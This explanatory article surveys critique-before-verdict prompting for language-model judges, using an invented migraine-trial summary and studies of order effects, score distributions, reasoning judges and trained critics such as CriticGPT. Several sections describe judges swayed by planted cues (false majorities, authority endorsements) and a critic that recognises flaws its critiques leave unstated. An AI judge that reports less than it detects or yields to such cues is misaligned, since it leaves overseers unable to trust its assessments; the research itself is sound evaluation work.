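# Critique-before-verdict prompting for language-model judges

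## What does it mean for a judge to write a critique before its verdict?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score a text or choose between texts. Its verdict is a score, a label such as "pass", or a choice. Many judges also write a critique, an assessment of the text's strengths and faults, either as free prose or under fixed headings. Critique-before-verdict prompting means telling the judge to write the critique before the verdict. In the opposite order, which was common in early 2023, the judge gives its verdict and then explains it.

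People use judges mostly because human reading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to grade chatbots on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions, most of them open-ended. Verdicts also serve as training rewards. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a judge checks a response against a list of criteria, and the weighted share it marks as met becomes the reward from which another model learns. A bad verdict in this set-up changes the model as well as misreporting its quality. Judges can also pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists all three uses.

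When judges check the quality of live products, the cost of writing starts to matter. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, wanted a satisfaction score for every session with a commercial chatbot, so they used a small regression to predict the score from the model's internal activations, with no written judgment. They put the cost at $4 per 100,000 sessions, against $124 for a large model that generates its judgment as text. They also grant that explicit written reasoning may suit tasks that need step-by-step deduction. Whether a critique is worth its cost therefore depends on how it affects the verdict.

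A judge can work pointwise, scoring one text alone, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. Pairwise judging becomes laborious with many candidates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of their number, while pointwise scores can miss small differences. The two methods need not agree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, both ways on the same responses, and its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.32% of pairs. (Two equal scores count as a conflict if the comparison picked a winner, and on a five-point scale equal scores are common.)

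### A summary that is true and incomplete

Suppose that a twelve-week trial tests a migraine drug on 600 adults, half of whom take a placebo. The trial is invented, but it will do for the whole subject. According to its report, patients on the drug had 4.1 fewer migraine days a month, against 1.9 fewer on placebo. Eleven of the 300 patients on the drug developed serious liver injury, and nobody on placebo did. A judge receives the full report together with this summary:

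> In a twelve-week randomized trial of 600 adults, the drug reduced migraine by 4.1 days a month, compared with 1.9 days for placebo.

Everything in the summary is true, but it has an omission, meaning that it leaves out relevant information it should contain. If it had given the reduction as 6.1 days, it would contain a commission error, which is a fault present in the text itself, such as a false or altered statement. The omission may also be cherry-picking, which means presenting true evidence because it favours one conclusion while leaving out the evidence against it. We can't tell from the summary alone, because a careless writer and a promotional one could produce the same sentence.

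### Why the order matters

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Let x be the input (here the instructions, the trial report and the summary), c the critique and v the verdict. A critique-first judge draws c from p(c | x) and then draws v from p(v | x, c). If c contains a sentence about liver injury, the model computes its verdict from an input that includes that sentence. A verdict-first judge draws v from p(v | x), without a critique, and then writes an explanation that depends on v. The explanation can defend or contradict the verdict but can't change it, because the verdict has already been written.

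Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out early, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, that an explanation generated after a conclusion gives that conclusion no support. A judge can also contradict a verdict it has already given. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told five small open models to compare two responses and answer with a single character, then let them keep writing. For four of the models, they compared the opening letter with the conclusion the model eventually reached. Qwen3-4B had argued its way to the other response in 15 of 271 cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in none of 300. When the two answers differ, the recorded verdict depends on the software that extracts it, and a program that takes the first letter records the choice that the judge went on to argue against.

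The order of the critique and the score can change the score substantially, even when the critique hardly changes. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had four GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), and swapped the "score" and "reasons" fields in the output format. One version of GPT-4 gave a mean score of 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first, although the reasons it gave were similar. Another version, gpt-4-1106-preview, scored about the same either way (7.69 and 7.54). The experiment had no human ratings for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the first version's harsher scores were more accurate.

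In the same data, gpt-4-1106-preview averaged 6.74 when the output format had no field for reasons, almost a point below its score-first average of 7.69. The reasons in the score-first format came after the score, so they cannot have raised it. But the request for reasons, which told the model to point out issues, is part of x and may have affected the score.

### The critique has a source too

It is tempting to stop at p(v | x, c) and conclude that a critique-first verdict rests on the critique. But the same model draws c from p(c | x), and whatever in x would have tilted an immediate verdict can tilt the critique as well. The overall chance of a given verdict is a sum over all the critiques that the judge might have written:

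p(v | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(v | x, c), summed over c.

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge mentions the liver injuries in 10% of its critiques. If it fails the summary 90% of the time when it mentions them and 5% of the time when it doesn't, it fails the summary in 13.5% of runs overall (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05). If it always failed the summary after mentioning the injuries, that figure would rise only to 14.5%. But if it kept the original failure rates and mentioned the injuries in 60% of its critiques, the figure would be 56%. Catching an omission therefore depends mostly on whether the critique mentions it, and writing the critique first does not by itself ensure that it will.

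Transcripts from Zheng and colleagues' paper show how a bias toward the first answer can enter a critique. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. With answer A shown first, it preferred A as the more detailed, noting that A covered dress code and language and that B did not. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, it preferred B as the more detailed and cited B's advice on titles and eye contact. Both critiques cite real content, but each lists the points in favour of whichever answer came first, and someone who saw only one of them would have little reason to object.

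In the other transcript, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90, and the two answers give incorrect totals of $115 and $295. GPT-4 began its critique by declaring $295 correct, then listed the three prices accurately but added them up to $295. When given the question without the two answers, it got the correct total of $280. The formal verdict came at the end, as the prompt required, but the judge had in effect given it in the opening sentence, before doing the arithmetic. These are single cases from a 2023 model, so they show that this can happen but not how often. A faulty critique might even do harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that an inaccurate critique anchors a weaker judge's verdict.

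The argument from order also assumes that a model writes from left to right, which diffusion language models don't do. They fill in a whole passage over a series of refinement steps, so a sentence's position doesn't show when the model settled it. In *Reasoning or Rationalization? (2026)*, a study of fact-checking, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fixed its verdict within the first few steps, well before it completed the justification, whichever order the prompt specified. The study attributes this partly to the easy true-or-false task.

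### Where the prompts came from

In the spring of 2023, a common template came from the evaluation of Vicuna, an open chatbot. GPT-4 first printed two scores on one line, then gave a comprehensive explanation below. In May, Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that the judge wrote its "evaluation evidence" before the scores.

The judge prompt that Zheng and colleagues published with MT-Bench in June also puts the explanation before the verdict. The pairwise version instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to begin with a short explanation comparing the two responses, and to disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. The model then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. In the pointwise version, it writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10. In a version for mathematics and reasoning, the judge first works out its own answer.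 GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that figure does not isolate the effect of putting the explanation first. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. Depth and detail are the closest to completeness, but none of the criteria directs the judge to look for what a response has left out.

In *G-EVAL* (March 2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues instead gave the model a description of the task and one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, and had it write its own evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The model then received these steps with the article and the summary, and filled in a form with room only for scores. The final score is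 an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

Strictly speaking, G-Eval is not critique-first, though people often cite it alongside the MT-Bench prompt as an example of reasoning before scoring. The model writes its evaluation steps before seeing the text, so the steps can't favour a particular summary, but the judge never writes down what it found. For the migraine summary, the steps would direct the judge to check the key points, and the form would hold only a number, with no record of whether the judge had counted the liver injuries as a key point.

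Later judges vary in how much they write before the verdict. *JudgeBench (2024)*, a benchmark for judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that states a preference with no explanation. It also includes the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own reference answer, then analyses both responses, then chooses. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues described critique-then-verdict, with a separate call for each criterion, as a common configuration for open-ended tasks.

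### What a critique is not

A visible critique is text in the judge's output that anyone can read and check against the source. A reasoning model also generates a long stretch of thinking before its output, up to a limit called the reasoning budget, and developers often hide some or all of this thinking. This complicates the comparison between critique-first and verdict-first judges, because a reasoning model that gives its verdict first still draws it from p(v | x, r), where r is the thinking and may contain something very like a critique. Villuri and colleagues switched off the thinking mode of their Qwen3 judges, so their result about opening letters does not carry over to judges that think first.

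A rubric lists what a judge should look for, whereas a critique describes what the judge found. A rubric might include "reports serious side effects", and a critique might note that an answer "leaves out eleven cases of liver injury". Either a person or the judge can write the rubric. Writing a rubric also had a different effect from reasoning when Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge changed its verdict on which of two answers was better after they swapped the order of the answers. Having judges write their own rubrics reduced this inconsistency by 16.1%, while deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement.

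Finally, some critiques are meant for human readers. *LLMs-as-Judges (2024)*, a survey, distinguishes explanations, which help users understand a verdict, from feedback, which suggests how to improve the text. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to help people find bugs in code, wrote its critiques for human reviewers. Such a critique can be useful even if it didn't influence a verdict, and it can be persuasive without being right. When human labellers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, so they often kept their choice despite finding the judgment reasonable.

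### Two critiques of the migraine summary

Here is one critique that a judge might write:

> The efficacy figures match the report, but the summary leaves out the eleven cases of serious liver injury among patients on the drug, compared with none on placebo. Anyone considering this treatment would need to know that. Score: 3 out of 10.

And here is another:

> The summary is clear and concise. It gives the size and length of the trial, compares the drug with placebo, and reports the figures accurately. Score: 9 out of 10.

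The critique that praises the summary has the same defect as the summary. It makes only true statements but leaves out the one that matters, so checking it sentence by sentence would turn up no error.

We also can't tell from the critique's wording how the judge arrived at the 9. The judge may have compared the summary with the report and given the injuries no weight. The clear prose may have produced the score, in which case the critique is a fair account of a poor judgment. Or the name of a famous hospital at the top of the page may have produced the score, and the judge wrote the remarks about clarity to support it. Only this last case is rationalization, meaning a critique that justifies a verdict produced by something the critique does not mention. The hospital's name would be a cue, meaning information that should not affect the verdict.

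Even a critique that catches the omission may be a rationalization. A judge that had seen an earlier reviewer's score of 3 might have looked for a fault to justify that score and found a real one. Its critique would then be both a rationalization and correct, and a reader of the summary would still benefit from it. Testing whether a critique finds what is missing therefore requires a different kind of experiment from testing whether it explains the verdict. To evaluate critique-first judging, we need to know how often writing the critique leads the judge to notice a fact that the text omitted or selected against and that the judge would otherwise have missed, and how often it only supplies reasons for the score the judge would have given on first impression.

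## Does writing first make verdicts more accurate?

The best-known early evidence for reasoning before a verdict comes from a test with only 20 judgments. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to mathematics questions. With the default MT-Bench prompt, it got 14 of the 20 wrong. When prompted to solve the problem itself before judging, it got 6 wrong. When given a reference answer it had worked out separately, it got 3 wrong.

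The default prompt already asked for an explanation before the verdict, so GPT-4 wrote first in all three conditions, and writing first doesn't explain the fall from 14 to 6. The other two prompts added a solution to check the answers against. GPT-4 also produced the reference answer without seeing the candidate answers, so it couldn't copy their mistakes as it had with the price of the books.

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate summaries and dialogue replies. Its ratings correlated better with human ratings when it had to explain them than when it gave only a number. This was true whether the explanation came before or after the rating, so at least part of the gain came from requesting an explanation rather than from having it written first.

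*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of paired responses in which only one follows the instruction. In its adversarial part, the other response looks better on the surface. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably improve accuracy on that part and often lowered it.

### Printed scores and averaged scores

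Part of the disagreement depends on how we read a score. A judge that scores from 1 to 9 gives each of the nine numbers a probability, and the score it prints is normally the most probable one. An average weighted by those probabilities, like G-Eval's, can separate two texts that have the same printed score.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared judges' scores with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The judges were GPT-4o, two small open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging. The test items came from MT-Bench and RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A judge received one point for favouring the preferred response and half a point for a tie.

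The judges worked in three ways. In pointwise scoring they saw one response at a time. In pairwise scoring they saw both and scored each, and in pairwise ranking they saw both and only named the better one. With averaged scores, the judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. In ranking, the explanation generally helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. These are the RewardBench totals, in per cent, for averaged verdicts:

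| Judge | Pointwise, explanation first | Pointwise, no explanation | Ranking, explanation first | Ranking, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

In pointwise scoring, the explanation lowered the small models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points but GPT-4o's by less than one. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's pointwise scores were slightly more accurate with the explanation (83.6% against 83.2%). The count of 30 out of 40 therefore mostly reflects the small models.

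The benefit of dropping the explanation is also mostly limited to averaged scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi dropped it, pointwise accuracy on RewardBench rose by 6.5 points on average with averaged scores, but by only 1.4 points with printed ones. GPT-4o's printed scores were slightly more accurate with the explanation (85.1%) than without it (84.0%).

Ranking was harder for the small models, and most needed the explanation. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below guessing. Its developers trained it to write feedback before a verdict, so the unfamiliar format may account for some of the drop. When Prometheus scored both responses instead of naming a winner, it reached 80.9% without an explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that scoring each response separately already works as a reasoning step.

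### Why a critique narrows the scores

Take the migraine summary, and a fuller version of it that adds the liver injuries. Suppose that a judge scores both from 1 to 9 without writing anything first, and that it gives the scores these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6.8 |
| Fuller summary | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7.2 |

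The printed score is 7 for both, which is a tie. The averages favour the fuller summary by 0.4.

Now suppose the judge first writes a critique of each summary, and both critiques say that the summary is clear and its figures are accurate. The judge then gives 7 a probability of 98% in both cases, with 1% each for 6 and 8, so both averages are 7.0. Writing critiques that didn't mention the injuries removed the judge's slight preference for the better summary.

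If the critique of the original had mentioned the missing injuries, the original's score might have dropped to 3, a much clearer signal than a difference of 0.4. So a narrower distribution does harm only when the critique adds less information than it removes.

We can see where the lost information goes by splitting up the variance of the score v, with x and c again standing for the input and the critique:

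Var(v | x) = E[Var(v | x, c)] + Var(E[v | x, c])

The left side is the total spread of scores across all the critiques that the judge might write. E[Var(v | x, c)] is the spread that remains, on average, once a critique is on the page. Var(E[v | x, c]) measures how much the average score moves from one critique to another. A judge that writes a single critique and then gives its score shows us only the spread that remains after that critique. If it could equally well have written a harsher one, nothing in the score reveals this. (A judge that scores immediately need not have exactly the distribution on the left side, because it never considers any critiques. The formula explains why one critique narrows the spread, not why an immediate score would be accurate.)

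When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the average standard deviation of its pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.3 on the nine-point scale. In ranking, where the two possible choices are 0 and 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which means GPT-4o put nearly all the probability on one choice.

The less likely scores also contained information about quality. When the judges gave no explanations, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. In those tied pairs, the averages, which include the less likely scores, favoured the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

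The same thing happened when GPT-4o ranked a whole list of responses, either directly or after comparing every pair in writing. On RM-Bench, which has six responses to each prompt, the rankings it gave agreed with the correct preferences 62.4% of the time after the written comparisons and 69.9% without them. On MT-Bench the figures were 83.7% and 86.8%.

One remedy is to have the judge write several critiques and average the scores that follow, which would restore some of the spread between critiques. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't try this, and it would take several times as much compute. They also used only one wording to request the explanation in each setting, and asked for a brief one, so their results provide little evidence about judges that write at length.

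### Reversing the order or dropping the explanation

In the dialogue experiment by Chen and colleagues, one version of GPT-4 scored more harshly when it gave its reasons before its score. The prompt contained special rules, including one that told the judge to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and repeated the test on a single set of dialogues, most scores became milder and the two orders gave more similar results. Giving reasons first may have made the judge follow its instructions more closely, because listing the issues gave it a count to apply the rule to. That would make its scores more accurate only if the instructions were good.

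Unlike Chen and colleagues, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with people, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They needed scores for hundreds of thousands of short machine-written passages, and they started from a method in which the judge explains before it scores. They got closer agreement with human raters when they asked for the score first, although they give no figures for the difference. With this change, the judge in practice stopped explaining, and its output fell from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

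The result probably depends on the task. The judge, an open model called OLMo2-32B-IT, scored passages 0, 1 or 2 on qualities such as fluency, or on whether they mentioned a given concept, such as carrots. A reader can easily see whether a passage mentions carrots, so an explanation adds little.

Feng and colleagues ran their swapped-order consistency test on thirteen models. The test suite, SAGE, has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from the same capable model. The judges normally wrote an explanation before the verdict, but in a second run they gave only the verdict.

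On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself on 22.1% of pairs with the explanation and 36.4% without it. On the hard set, seven judges became less consistent without the explanation and six became more consistent. Some of these changes were large. Qwen3-30B's contradiction rate rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

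Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to write an explanation on hard items, while the strongest can do without one. Their data only loosely fit this conclusion. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard set, yet it improved from 50.2% to 41.7% (lower is better) when it stopped explaining.

On the mathematics questions in the hard set, nine of the thirteen judges were more consistent without explanations, although one would expect explanations to help most there. This may be because one capable model wrote all six answers, so many pairs may contain two correct ones. A judge that answers immediately can call a tie, but a judge that has to write a comparison will usually find some difference between the answers, and may find a different one when their order changes. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the benefit is clearer on the easy set.

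A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on this measure. Across the thirteen models, the more consistent judges made fewer errors on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that correlation compares different models, so it doesn't establish that a prompt which makes a given model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

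### Judges that reason at length

Results for writing first look much better when the judge is a reasoning model that can think for as long as it needs. Some models let users switch reasoning on or off, which allows a fairly clean comparison.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with and without reasoning, using the same prompts. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, by 10.5 points and needed 1.82 times the computation. Showing the same model seven worked examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and needed about eight times the computation.

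The gain from reasoning varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat, from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons, and from 77.1% to 96.1% on mathematics and coding. On safety, reasoning raised accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, but a rubric without any reasoning raised it to 95.3%. The rubric described what a proper refusal contains and which failures to penalise. When a verdict depends on policy, giving the judge the policy apparently helps more than having it reason for longer.

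Reasoning can't make up for too little ability either. Even with reasoning on, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on both difficult chat and safety.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The gains relative to cost were largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small and accuracy sometimes fell. In the individual cases they read, reasoning helped when a judge had to check steps or test whether an answer was consistent with itself. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, and harmful when the judge brought in considerations unrelated to the question.

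One paper concludes that a system should decide case by case whether to use reasoning. Its method trains a small router to send each comparison to a judge with or without reasoning, to get as many correct verdicts as possible while keeping average compute under a limit. Because future cases may differ from the training data, the training gives extra weight to comparisons where the router does badly or uses a lot of compute.

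A judge should also ignore irrelevant cues, but the evidence that reasoning helps with this is weaker. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant statements to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the assistants, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict in 91.8% of cases with reasoning on and 86.6% with it off. Its verdicts were also more stable with reasoning on when they swapped the order of the responses (91.3% against 83.4%) and when they padded the worse response (83.5% against 73.9%).

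Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, used larger models and a harsher version of the test, in which the false majority always backed the wrong answer. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same developer. They also compared a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from Llama 3.3 with Llama 3.3 itself. On one set of human preferences, the accuracy of every judge fell once the false majority appeared:

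| Judge | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75% | 19% |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | 73% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 65% |

Each reasoning model did somewhat better than its ordinary counterpart but much worse than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. A model's resistance to this cue evidently depends on more than whether it reasons first.

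On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 was considerably harder to mislead than DeepSeek-V3. When the prompt attached an authority's endorsement to a wrong answer in chemistry, R1's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, while V3's fell from 51% to 20%. These were multiple-choice questions with ten options, so a model that can work out the answer has little need to rely on an endorsement. The smaller reasoning model was easier to mislead than Llama 3.3. With the same kind of endorsement on history questions, its accuracy fell from 61% to 29%, while Llama 3.3's fell from 69% to 52%.

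Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that reasoning models became more likely to choose the later of two options when they placed a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two. Such phrases are common in a reasoning model's own thinking just before it changes its answer, which may explain the effect.

### Current models

Most of the judges discussed so far are small or old by late-2026 standards. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models judged whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were correct, at either low or medium reasoning effort. The effort setting changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, while the choice of model changed it by 1.2.

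This evidence is limited in two ways. First, the judges received the verified answer to each question, so they only had to decide whether two answers matched, and even the low effort setting allowed some reasoning. Second, the labels came partly from the judges themselves. For 553 of the 600 items, the correct verdict was whatever at least 90% of the judge designs had agreed on, which limits how often a design could be scored wrong. But the results were almost the same on the 47 disputed items, which the researchers settled by hand. On those items, the effort setting changed accuracy by 0.3 points, and the choice of model changed it by 12.7 points.

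The instructions more clearly affected which mistakes the judges made. Compared with a minimal prompt, a long prompt with detailed principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the share of errors in which judges accepted a wrong answer from 81.3% to 52.4%. The prompts differ in several ways, so we can't attribute this change to the procedure alone. Two prompts with equal accuracy can have very different effects when the verdicts are used to train another model, because a lenient judge rewards wrong answers and a strict one penalises right ones.

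More reasoning made a bigger difference in a task where the judge had no answer to compare with. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges that assess each step an AI agent takes while operating a computer. Judges from the GPT-5.6 family generally did better on most measures with more reasoning, and a smaller model with more reasoning often beat a larger one with less, at a lower cost.

Accuracy didn't rise steadily with more reasoning, however. Some judges did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a tight limit cut their reasoning off before it reached a conclusion. On one question, whether the agent's current subgoal was feasible, two of the GPT-5.6 models tended to get worse as they reasoned more. They became too optimistic, perhaps because they thought of more ways the plan could work.

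### Which tasks benefit

For answers that a judge can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code, the evidence favours writing first if the judge uses the writing to check the answer. A short explanation may not include that check. On the mathematics and coding part of RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B's averaged pointwise scores were right 70.2% of the time after a brief explanation and 81.9% of the time without one. The Qwen3 model that gained 19 points on the same material had a full reasoning mode. The two models differ and work in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it agrees with the 20 mathematics judgments from 2023, where the judge improved once it had a worked solution. If a reliable reference answer already exists, giving it to the judge is probably better than asking for more reasoning.

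A weak judge should normally write something before choosing between two responses. For a strong judge, the effect is small and could go either way. When GPT-4o explained first, it lost 1.9 points on RewardBench and gained 1.4 on MT-Bench. How the results from the two presentation orders are combined can matter far more. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B explain and then choose, with ties allowed. When they took its most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two verdicts, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%. When they averaged the probabilities from both orders and then took the most likely verdict, accuracy was 73.1% with the same critiques.

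A critique is least justified for pointwise scores of general quality. If the probabilities are available, averaging them without a critique takes less compute and, for small models, is clearly more accurate. For the many people who see only the printed score, the difference in accuracy is slight, so they might still want a critique to check against the source. These benchmarks measure agreement with an overall preference, and a critique could help with omissions without changing that agreement much. People should keep to whichever order they choose, because a shift like the one in the dialogue experiment would look on a dashboard like a sudden change in product quality.

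## What do models trained to write critiques find, and what do they invent?

Most of the judges discussed so far are only prompted to write critiques, whereas trained critics are models trained specifically for that task. Their developers have to check whether the reported faults are real, so their experiments give more direct evidence about the content of critiques than benchmarks of overall preference do.

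### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Most of the critiques their model wrote were also about missing coverage.

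Human evaluators then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could use, edit or ignore them. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults. For summaries the model had written itself, evaluators working alone found a fault 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Those who saw critiques found a fault 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the additional faults were minor, though the number of serious ones also rose.

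In an earlier trial, evaluators listed more faults when given more critiques. They averaged 0.74 faults per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether evaluators listed more faults with the model's critiques simply because they accepted bad ones. They had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each, such as a statement that contradicted the passage or an important detail left out. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summary writers considered 73% of the critiques from unaided evaluators valid, and 71% of those from evaluators with help. The model's critiques therefore helped evaluators find real faults without noticeably increasing the share of false ones.

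Even with help, evaluators found only 45% of the hidden flaws. That rate covers both omissions and false statements, so it doesn't measure how often they caught omissions alone.

It can be unclear whether an omission counts as a fault. One of the published samples is a one-sentence summary of a story about a world with an eighth day. A reviewer marked the critique "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful but "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. Perhaps the reviewer saw the missing detail as optional, or was inconsistent.

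### Recognising a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary contained any flaw. They wanted to know whether it recognised flaws that it didn't state in its critiques.

One experiment compared two ways of choosing between two summaries that the model had written on the same topic. The first used the model's yes-or-no answers and kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the summary with the less serious fault was kept.

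The yes-or-no answers picked better summaries than the critiques did, which suggests that the model detected some flaws that its critiques left out. The gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. Among simpler tasks, the yes-or-no answers did better on logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the model recognised the style of a writer whose summaries often drew criticism, and answered "yes" without identifying any specific flaw. In that case, there was no unstated criticism.

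Another test was closer to what a judge does. The model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, using either its yes-or-no answer or its helpfulness rating for its own best critique. The yes-or-no answer was more accurate, however many critiques the model wrote. But a critique can be helpful without identifying a serious fault. In one sample, the model gave its highest helpfulness rating to a critique that corrected "principals" to "principles". Rating how serious each fault was might have worked better.

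The model answered yes or no before writing its critique (verdict-first order). When the researchers wanted a critique, they filled in "yes" themselves, so the model had to name a fault even in a perfect summary, where it could only invent one.

### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code instead of summaries. They also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, which gives each output a reward and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 model that reads a user's question and ChatGPT's answer, usually Python code, and comments on possible problems.

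Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.

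McAleese and colleagues used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique overall. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's prediction as the reward.

Inserting the bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Without a known bug, a rater may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may miss the same problem the critique missed. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

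### Choosing among 28 critiques

Once trained, CriticGPT can write many candidate critiques and submit the best, using a method McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique follows a quoted passage of the answer, so the search can force another comment by adding the marker that opens a quotation.

In the first round, the program adds this marker, the critic writes four continuations, and the program keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. In each of the next three rounds, the program removes the endings of the two it kept, adds another marker to each, has the critic continue each one in four ways, and again keeps the best two.

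The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the 3 later rounds produces 4 continuations for each of the 2 critiques kept, or 8 critiques per round, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28.

From all 28, the program selects the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of highlights,

where b is the bonus for each highlight. Say that a critique with two highlights has a score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.4 (the numbers are invented). With b = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program picks the short critique. With b = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. Developers can therefore make the critiques longer or shorter without retraining the critic. In most of the reported results, CriticGPT's critiques had four highlights on average.

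### What CriticGPT found

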